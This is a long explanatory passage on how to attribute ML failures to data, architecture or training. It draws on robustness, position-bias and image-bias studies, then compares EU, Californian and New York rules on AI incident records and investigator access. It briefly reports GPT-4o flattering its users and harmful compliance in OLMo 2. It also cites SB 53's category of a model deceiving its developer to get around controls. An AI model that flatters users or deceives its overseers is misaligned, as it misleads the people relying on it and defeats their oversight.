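A common way to get a single figure for each factor is to average its effect over the possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values. They are (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 points for the data and (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 points for the architecture. Each value is the factor's separate effect plus half of the interaction.

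Splitting the three shared points equally is a convention, because they need both changes and no measurement of the four models could show that 1.5 of them belong to the data. Under this rule the shares always add up to the total and nobody can alter them by choosing a convenient order, but they do depend on how the investigator lists the factors. Suppose the new data consist of new pictures and new labels, and neither helps without the other. If the investigator lists pictures, labels and architecture as three factors, there are six orders to average over, and each factor gets 3 points. The data's share rises from 5.5 to 6 and the architecture's falls from 3.5 to 3, although the models are the same. The four error rates are the finding, so anyone who publishes shares should publish the rates beside them.

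### How many runs a diagnosis takes

Models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, so each of the four rates partly depends on chance. Suppose the error rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, which is larger than the architecture's 2-point gain on the old data. Even if the true gain is 2 points, a comparison of two single runs would show no improvement about one time in six.

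More runs reduce the uncertainty slowly. With n runs per condition, the standard error of a difference is 1.5 × √(2/n), so reducing it to 0.5 takes 18 runs per condition, or 72 for all four. The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four averages. Its standard error is 3/√n, which for single runs is as large as the interaction, and reducing it to 0.5 takes 36 runs per condition. Estimating the Shapley shares that precisely takes only 9, since every run contributes to both comparisons. A developer with a limited budget can therefore estimate the shares fairly precisely without knowing whether the two changes interact.

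Using the same seed for all four models doesn't solve the problem, because it leads to different random choices once the dataset or the network changes.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) revised a well-known claim about architecture by matching the training. Convolutional networks (CNNs), long the standard for images, slide small filters across a picture, while transformers use attention to relate distant parts of it. Early comparisons had found transformers more robust, meaning that they lost less accuracy on altered or unusual pictures. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that those comparisons had also varied the models' size and training. One had compared a transformer with 86 million parameters to a convolutional network with 25 million. For their own test, Bai, Mei and colleagues chose two networks of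 similar size and almost equal accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The researchers first tested adversarial examples, which are pictures deliberately changed in ways that people barely notice but that make a model misclassify them. After they trained both networks on such pictures, the transformer classified 40.3% of attacked pictures correctly and the convolutional network 32.3%. With the transformer's activation function, the convolutional network also reached 40.3%. Against an attack that pastes patches onto a picture, the transformer classified 47.7% correctly and the convolutional network 19.7%. When the researchers trained the convolutional network on cut-up and distorted pictures, as they had the transformer, it reached 52.4%.

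Bai and colleagues count both changes as part of the "training recipe", but an activation function is part of a network's fixed structure. Their first result therefore points to an architectural feature other than attention as the cause, and only the patch result points to training.

On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that are hard to recognise, the transformer kept most of its lead even after the researchers improved the convolutional network's training. The transformer scored 12.2%, against 3.2% for the convolutional network with its usual training and 6.3% with the best recipe they found. Training therefore explained about 3 points of the 9-point gap. How much of the rest is due to architecture depends on whether the networks are matched by size or by accuracy on ordinary pictures. With a longer training schedule, the transformer beat the convolutional network of similar size by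 10.4 points, but it beat one that was twice as large and equally accurate on ordinary pictures by only 1.6.

Training recipe and architecture also interact. Training the transformer with the convolutional network's recipe cut its score against adversarial examples from 40.3% to 31.9%, which wiped out its lead. The convolutional network's adversarial training collapsed when it used the transformer's optimiser. No recipe is neutral between the two, and later studies handled this in opposite ways. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objected that Bai and colleagues had put the transformer at a disadvantage by shortening its training and dropping some of its techniques, and compared each network under its own standard recipe. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) gave every network the transformer's full recipe, and the convolutional network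 still lagged on unusual pictures. The first approach suits someone choosing a model to deploy, while the second comes closer to isolating the architecture, but only under a recipe designed for the transformer.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. Most classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of a standard test set, but CLIP lost only 6. CLIP and similar models were the first to show such large gains in robustness, so learning from language was an obvious explanation.

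Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the size of the training set, the mixture of pictures in it, language during training, language in the prompts at test time, and CLIP's training objective. To isolate language, they recovered the original captions for 463,622 pictures that already had class labels. They could then train one model on captions and another on labels, with the same pictures. They compared the models by effective robustness:

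effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual pictures − accuracy expected from the score on ordinary pictures

A model that does better on ordinary pictures usually does better on unusual ones too, so effective robustness counts only the accuracy on unusual pictures beyond what the model's accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. Training with captions brought no clear gain on this measure. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause of the gains in effective robustness.

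They still give language an indirect role, because a developer who can train on captions doesn't need consistent labels and can use a far more varied collection of images. Someone looking for a root cause might therefore trace it to the decision to use captions, even though captions add little when the images stay the same.

The evidence has limits. The best caption-trained model in the controlled comparison reached only 31.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) studied a different ability, transfer to new recognition tasks. Whether captions helped or harmed transfer depended on how many there were, how well they described the pictures and how much they varied, so data and method interacted here too.

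### When a developer can train only once

The models in those studies are now old, but the same difficulty arises in newer comparisons, which are more expensive to run. The developers of ModernBERT, a language model for tasks such as classifying text, reported that it beat the earlier DeBERTaV3, but did not disclose their training data. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained a French ModernBERT on the dataset used for an existing French DeBERTaV3 model. The older design scored higher on every measure, for instance 83.0 against 81.3 on question answering. A second ModernBERT, trained on a larger and cleaner dataset, scored 81.1 on the same task.

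So ModernBERT's original lead may have come from its data, though a French experiment can't settle a claim about English models. The study also tested only three of the four combinations of design and data. Nobody trained the DeBERTaV3 design on the cleaner data, so the study can't show whether that design would have benefited more from it. The two designs also differ in their training objective as well as their architecture.

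One ModernBERT run took 1,300 GPU hours, so 72 runs would take 93,600. Antoun and colleagues pretrained each of their two versions once and repeated only the fine-tuning, with five seeds. Their error margins therefore reflect only the variation between fine-tuning runs, and a different pretraining seed might have changed the scores further.

An investigator usually cannot pretrain a large language model even a second time. Seed variation can be estimated from smaller models, but the estimate may not hold at the larger size. Without an estimate, the margin of error on a 2-point difference between two large models is unknown. The investigator has two substitutes for full retraining that take less compute.

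Partial retraining repeats only the last stage of training, as in the OLMo 2 experiment on preference data. It is a sound test of the data used in that stage, but it can seldom test the architecture, because most structural choices have to be in place from the start of training.

The other substitute is to retrain small models, which works if the effect doesn't change with size. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it does. Models trained on pictures alone had done worse than CLIP at answering questions about images, and researchers often blamed the lack of language. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same two billion pictures, at sizes from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. CLIP's scores largely levelled off after 3 billion, while the picture-only models kept improving and from 5 billion could beat CLIP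 on average. An investigator who tested only the smallest size would have concluded that language gives an advantage, but that advantage disappears in larger models. Extra size did not help the picture-only models when they were trained on a smaller, more conventional dataset, so the reversal needed both large models and plenty of data. Comparing several sizes is useful because a gap that shrinks steadily as models grow is poor evidence about the largest one.

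### Are adversarial examples a fault of the data?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples come from the data rather than from a bug in the network. On their account, pictures contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people and can be disturbed by a tiny change. Training a model only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns.

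In the main experiment, the researchers took a picture, say, of a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until a model classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and did the same throughout the dataset, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. A new model trained on this dataset still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must therefore have carried information about what cats look like. The researchers also built a dataset that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model.

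*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that the patterns are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some attacks exploit patterns in the data but argues that others, which it calls "adversarial bugs", come from blind spots in one model's particular weights.

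Faults of data and faults of architecture should behave differently when a model is retrained. If an altered picture fools most models trained on the same data with different random seeds, a pattern in the data is a likely explanation. If it fools only the original model, the cause is probably a bug in that model. The test isn't conclusive, because networks with the same architecture might share a weakness.

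Even when the data supply the pattern, they may not be the whole cause of the fault. Bai and colleagues changed a network's activation function but kept the same pictures, and its score against attacks rose by 8 points. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between what people mean by robustness and the patterns in the data. The labels are correct and the model is accurate, but people want it to ignore something that helps it predict.

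### The neglected middle of long inputs

A similar dispute concerns language models that read long documents. Liu and colleagues found that these models do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle of the document than when it is near the beginning or end. A model checking an 80-page contract might miss a clause on page 40.

Part of the explanation may lie in the attention pattern. In most language models a causal mask lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words. Residual connections carry a word's own values past each layer. Take an invented, untrained network with four words and two layers, where each layer gives a word half of its own previous value and half of the average over all words so far. After the second layer, the last position is made up of the four words in these proportions:

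| Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Even before training, a word's influence follows a U-shape across positions. Word 1 has more influence than words 2 and 3 because every later word has already absorbed some of it. Word 4 has the most because the residual connections preserve it.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this result for long inputs and many layers. It finds that influence from the middle is on the order of 1/(H−1)!, where H is the number of layers, and that the curve persists after standard pretraining. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also include positional encoding, which gives a model information about each word's position. They claim more cautiously that the combination often produces a U-shape and can help explain the neglect of the middle.

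*Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead traces the neglect to the training tasks. In its experiments, models trained on tasks that required information from anywhere in a long input favoured the beginning, while those trained on tasks weighted towards recent information favoured the end. Training on both together produced the U-shape. On this view, the model has adapted to its tasks and hasn't lost any information.

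Both explanations predict that the curve will survive ordinary pretraining, which keeps the causal mask and uses ordinary text, so its survival isn't evidence for one over the other. A decisive experiment would vary the two separately, by training models with and without the mask on tasks that do and don't reward attention to the middle. The 2025 study partly did this and found weaker position effects in models that can read in both directions, so its own results support a role for architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* does not claim that the bias is insurmountable. The findings are compatible if the architecture creates an initial bias that training can strengthen or weaken, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a large commercial model.

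A successful repair also doesn't establish whether a fault came from the data or the architecture. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists remedies of both kinds, including recalibrated attention, extra training data and the removal of the causal mask. Extra examples with answers in the middle could compensate for a bias that the architecture had caused.

### Is bias "a data problem"?

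A well-known public argument over whether bias comes from data or design began in June 2020 with PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. It searches the output of an image generator, StyleGAN, for an invented face that would look the same if pixelated. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, rejected the framing, and a press report in the AI Incident Database quotes her as "sick" of it. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2020), LeCun then clarified that the bias in this case clearly came from the data and that data are the main source of bias in most modern systems, though he had not meant that they are the only source.

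Some evidence supported LeCun's view that the data was at fault. PULSE's developers also thought the bias had probably come from StyleGAN's training data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained the system on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama by using the same generator and starting the search from different random points, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)...* (2020). A few pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that the search method mattered.

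*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) explains how a search method can add to a bias in the data. Suppose 80% of the training pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and a cat photograph is twice as likely as a dog photograph to produce a particular blurry picture. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the blurry picture shows a dog is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always picks the more likely animal will produce a dog every time. Posterior sampling, which picks at random according to the probabilities, will produce a cat a third of the time.

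They tested both PULSE and posterior sampling with generators trained on different mixtures, using pictures reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. The last column follows from their error counts:

| Training data and test pictures | Search method | Cats turned into dogs | Cats among the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 110 of 125 (88%) | 6% |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 94 of 125 (75%) | 23% |
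| 50% cats | PULSE | 225 of 500 (45%) | 52% |
| 50% cats | Posterior sampling | 223 of 500 (45%) | 51% |

Whether the data or the method matters more depends on the measure. The data matter far more to whether a cat comes out as a cat. Balancing the data cut PULSE's error rate on cats from 88% to 45%, while changing the method cut it only to 75%. If the concern is that cats vanish from the results, either change nearly solves the problem. The method matters more when the picture holds more detail. At 8 by 8 pixels, with 20% cats, PULSE turned 81% of cats into dogs, compared with 56% for posterior sampling.

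Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is in the majority and the pictures are at all ambiguous, no method can both give all groups equal error rates and keep their proportions right, so choosing a measure involves a choice of values. Their experiment used only one generator for each mixture, so it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance between training runs. In their tests on human faces, the two methods used different generators, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model.

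Sara Hooker's *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021) makes the most developed case against the data-only view. It argues that models don't simply reflect their data, because some design choices do more harm than others. The length of training and the use of privacy techniques, for example, can affect accuracy for groups with few examples. Hooker adds that better data can't be the whole remedy, because real-world data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause bias. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often unobtainable, since records about people reflect existing inequalities. The Verge points out that even a dataset that matched the British population would be mostly white, and a model trained on it could still do worse on people who aren't white.

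The best reply for the data side is that design can only partly make up for missing information. Posterior sampling still got three quarters of the cats wrong when cats were scarce. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test for this at all was "astounding", and neither side's technical argument fully answers that objection. Raji traces the causes back further than LeCun does, to the people who build such systems. As with any accident, how far back an investigator traces the causes depends partly on what the investigator hopes to change.

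### The cause and the cheapest repair

Hooker also argues that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. This claim about repair could be true even of a bias that came entirely from the data. Likewise, showing that the data caused a failure doesn't establish that the developer should collect more.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the new dataset costs $400,000 and the new architecture costs $50,000. The data have the larger Shapley share, but if the developer needs an error rate of 10% or less, the new architecture is enough and costs an eighth as much. An error rate of 8% requires the new data, and 5% requires both changes. The developer can make each of these decisions from the four error rates and the two prices, without the Shapley shares.

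Some repairs don't address any suspected cause. A lawyer can move the important clause to the start of the document, whatever made the language model miss text in the middle. The fleet operator can lower the confidence threshold so that the car reacts to fainter detections. That might prevent the next collision within a day, though it would cause more false alarms and sudden braking. But if the car missed people because labels were missing from the training data, lowering the threshold doesn't add those labels, and the next model trained on the same pictures will probably miss the same people.

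## Who keeps the records and who may examine them

Someone has to examine the training data to discover that labels were missing, and usually only the developer has that data. Ezell and colleagues note that developers hold the full logs and documentation of their systems but do most of their analysis in private and have little incentive to share some of what they find. What outsiders can learn therefore depends largely on which records the law requires developers to keep and who may ask to see them.

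### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a system it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component of a medical device, to write technical documentation and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers the design choices and the reasons for them, the architecture, the training methods, the source, labelling and cleaning of the data, and the test reports. An investigator of the dusk accident would want most of this. But the Act's list does not mention checkpoints, seeds or training logs, so a developer could comply and still have no checkpoints to search.

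High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run, so the logs contain evidence only from use. The developer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The definition does not cover a flaw that researchers find before it harms anyone, such as EchoLeak.

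After reporting, the developer must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule matters for learned systems because retraining a model and overwriting the old one destroys the main piece of evidence.

On paper, the Act gives national authorities broad access to evidence from development. They may examine the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They may see the source code only if they give reasons and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

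Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, lists these delays as 16 and 12 months, respectively.

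The Omnibus did not change the start date of the reporting duty in Article 73, which *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) gives as August 2026. But the duty applies to developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those the Omnibus postponed, so it seems unlikely that anyone will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Even then, the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

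The car in the dusk accident would not be covered. Cars, aircraft and trains belong to a group of products that the EU regulates mainly through separate laws. Those laws are due to adopt requirements like the Act's rules on documentation and logging, but the Omnibus does not say that they will all adopt Article 73. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but it does require the Commission to write equivalent rules for machines, including rules on incident reporting, that apply by August 2028.

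Records can also be split between companies. If a firm turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, the original developer has to hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The developer has no such duty if it had clearly stated that nobody should use the system this way. An investigator might then find that the firm responsible for the system has no records of how the underlying model was trained.

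### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Article 113*, the Act's timetable, sets their starting date as 2 August 2025, which the Omnibus did not change. Developers have to document the architecture, the training methods and data, the tests and their results, and the measures taken against risks.

Developers of models that the Act considers a "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

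A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties, and it is the only one of these texts that explicitly requires a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, under which the analysis must include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. A faulty reward or a bad dataset would count as such a factor. The final Code of July 2025 kept the requirement for a root-cause analysis. But when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out the analysis or what information to base it on, so a developer might trace an incident only as far as the user's prompt and call that the root cause.

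### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last kind must be reported even if nobody has been hurt.

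The report can be very short. The state asks the developer to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, state plainly what happened, and say whether it was using the model internally, but not to explain how training produced the behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied its definition of a safety incident to a critical-harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which describes events but not their causes.

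| Rule | What the developer keeps or reports | Development records or only the event? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk documentation | Design, data, training methods, tests | Development records |
| AI Act, high-risk logs | Events while the system runs | Only use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, followed by an investigation | The event first; causes in development if the investigation gets that far |
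| AI Act, general-purpose models | Architecture, training, tests, risk measures | Development records |
| EU Code of Practice | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | Both, but with no set depth |
| SB 53 | A short statement of the incident | Only the event |
| RAISE Act | Incidents under California's definition | The definition covers only the event |

### What the report forms ask about causes

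A first report is due within days, when the developer may still know little about the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues compared how three templates handle this: the European Commission's, the OECD's and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Template | Questions about the cause | Questions about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | What went wrong and what is the likely cause; the definite root cause can wait for the final report | Product number, software and firmware versions |
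| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures of data, model or system | How people used it, its autonomy, other systems involved |
| CSET | Detailed categories from the start | Documents describing the system, the model and the datasets |

Early choices among the OECD's categories would often be guesses, even though the categories seem more informative than the Commission's two open questions. After the dusk accident, the developer might tick "data" because someone remembered a shortage of evening pictures, when the fault was in the image resolution. A regulator who added up such choices over a thousand reports would have a precise count of first impressions rather than of causes. OpenAI had all the records, yet its own explanation of why GPT-4o flattered its users changed within days.

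The Commission's approach suits diagnosis, provided that someone requires a proper final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. CSET asks for dataset documents, which at least give an investigator a starting point.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own template. It separates what the system did from why the reporter thinks it did it, and lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It doesn't offer the same marks for each suspected cause, though they would be useful there, and it has no field for the dataset version or the change log.

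### What crash investigators may demand

Air accident investigators can examine a company's records themselves instead of relying on what it chooses to report. Under the EU's Regulation 996/2010, they get immediate access to the flight recorders and free access to relevant records held by the airline, the manufacturer and the holder of the design approval. In the United States, the NTSB may inspect any record, process or facility related to an accident it is investigating, and it can issue subpoenas. It has the same powers in the road crashes it investigates. In the Tempe case, it examined Uber's design and safety management as well as the car's log.

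The NTSB does not punish anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A company therefore has somewhat less to fear from a frank account of its mistakes.

The AI Office now has the closest equivalent among the powers described here. In the Omnibus, the European Union put it in charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials may:

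- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and question its staff
- order the company to give access to a system and explain it
- order the company to retain data and documents
- bring in independent experts.

A company may decline a simple request for information. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

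These powers exist to check whether a company has broken the AI Act, not to find out why a model failed, and a developer could comply with every rule and still have an accident. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and the decisions it has to publish concern breaches and commitments, so the public might never see an explanation of the failure. An order to retain data also can't recover what the company has already deleted. Aircraft carry flight recorders because the law requires them in advance, but none of these rules requires developers to save checkpoints.

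None of the laws described here sets up a body whose main job is to find out why AI systems fail. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators who get the data may lack the technical expertise to analyse it.

### How long logs last and what developers publish

Companies largely set their own retention periods for systems outside the high-risk rules. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, or longer if the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing.

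Keeping logs for thirty days is enough if somebody notices a failure at once. But if an agent fills in a tax return wrongly on 1 March and the tax office writes in June, the log will have been deleted at the end of March, and nobody can establish whether the agent misread a document or never received it. Even the six months required for high-risk systems may be too short for harm that appears only when many results are analysed together. A researcher comparing a year of a hiring tool's decisions might find half the logs gone.

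Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They also suggest a longer default period for riskier work, such as agents that make financial decisions or use a customer's accounts to buy things.

Public accounts of the records companies keep are incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Eight clearly offered rewards for finding flaws, six had clear channels for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them. The companies may do more than they publish. The survey covered monitoring after release, not whether the companies would let outsiders see training data or checkpoints.

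Few of the models described earlier had public development records. Outsiders could trace harmful compliance in OLMo 2 because its developer had published the data and intermediate checkpoints. The Marin project described its own failed repairs in detail. The public has only OpenAI's account of the goblins and the flattery in ChatGPT.

### How much access an investigator needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers all its parameters, so the auditor can compute gradients or fine-tune a copy. Outside-the-box access covers the training code, data, documentation and results of internal tests. They argue that black-box tests can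 miss serious faults and give little help in explaining those they find.

For diagnosing accidents, the strongest case is for outside-the-box access, which includes the training script. An auditor with every parameter might still be unable to tell whether dark pictures were deleted from the training data or given a weight of zero, but anyone with the training script could. White-box tools were also of limited help in the AuditBench experiment.

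Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log that records, for every new version of a model, the data, feedback and learning methods used in the update and any changes to the scaffolding. This is a modest request, because a company that manages its software well will already have most of this information. With such a log for the GPT-4o update, an outside investigator could at least have started from the same list of possible causes as OpenAI. For serious incidents, they also propose giving investigators access to the version of the model that failed, in the environment where it failed.

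Developers have several reasons to object to giving outsiders access. A dataset or a reward design may have cost millions and be worth copying, and anyone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Investigators could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, so that no copy leaves the company. British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, so companies can work with outside examiners. But if only a few officials see the evidence, nobody else can check their conclusions. Ezell and colleagues propose partial publication or regular reports on trends, from which the public would learn more about patterns than about any particular accident.

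Privacy is harder to deal with. Activity logs may contain medical questions, passwords and private letters. Companies can replace names with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data coded this way. The law sometimes puts privacy before evidence. Under the Omnibus, developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a system, but they must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They may not pass the data to anyone else. An investigator who later doubts the correction can't repeat the test on the same data.

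Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for a large company. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. Thirty days of logs would take up 60 terabytes and cost $1,200 a month, and two years of logs would cost about $29,000 a month. A thousand checkpoints of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would cost $40,000 a month, or several times that with the optimiser's state. These figures are invented, but the totals are small compared with the cost of training such a model. A small firm could save fewer checkpoints.

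The last objection is legal exposure. A developer that records its doubts about a dataset may be creating evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it, and Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than what US law gives NTSB reports, because a court could still read the developer's account and draw its own conclusions. Stronger protection might produce franker reports but could also make it harder for injured people to prove their case. One compromise would be to keep the investigators' conclusions out of court and leave the underlying records available to both sides.
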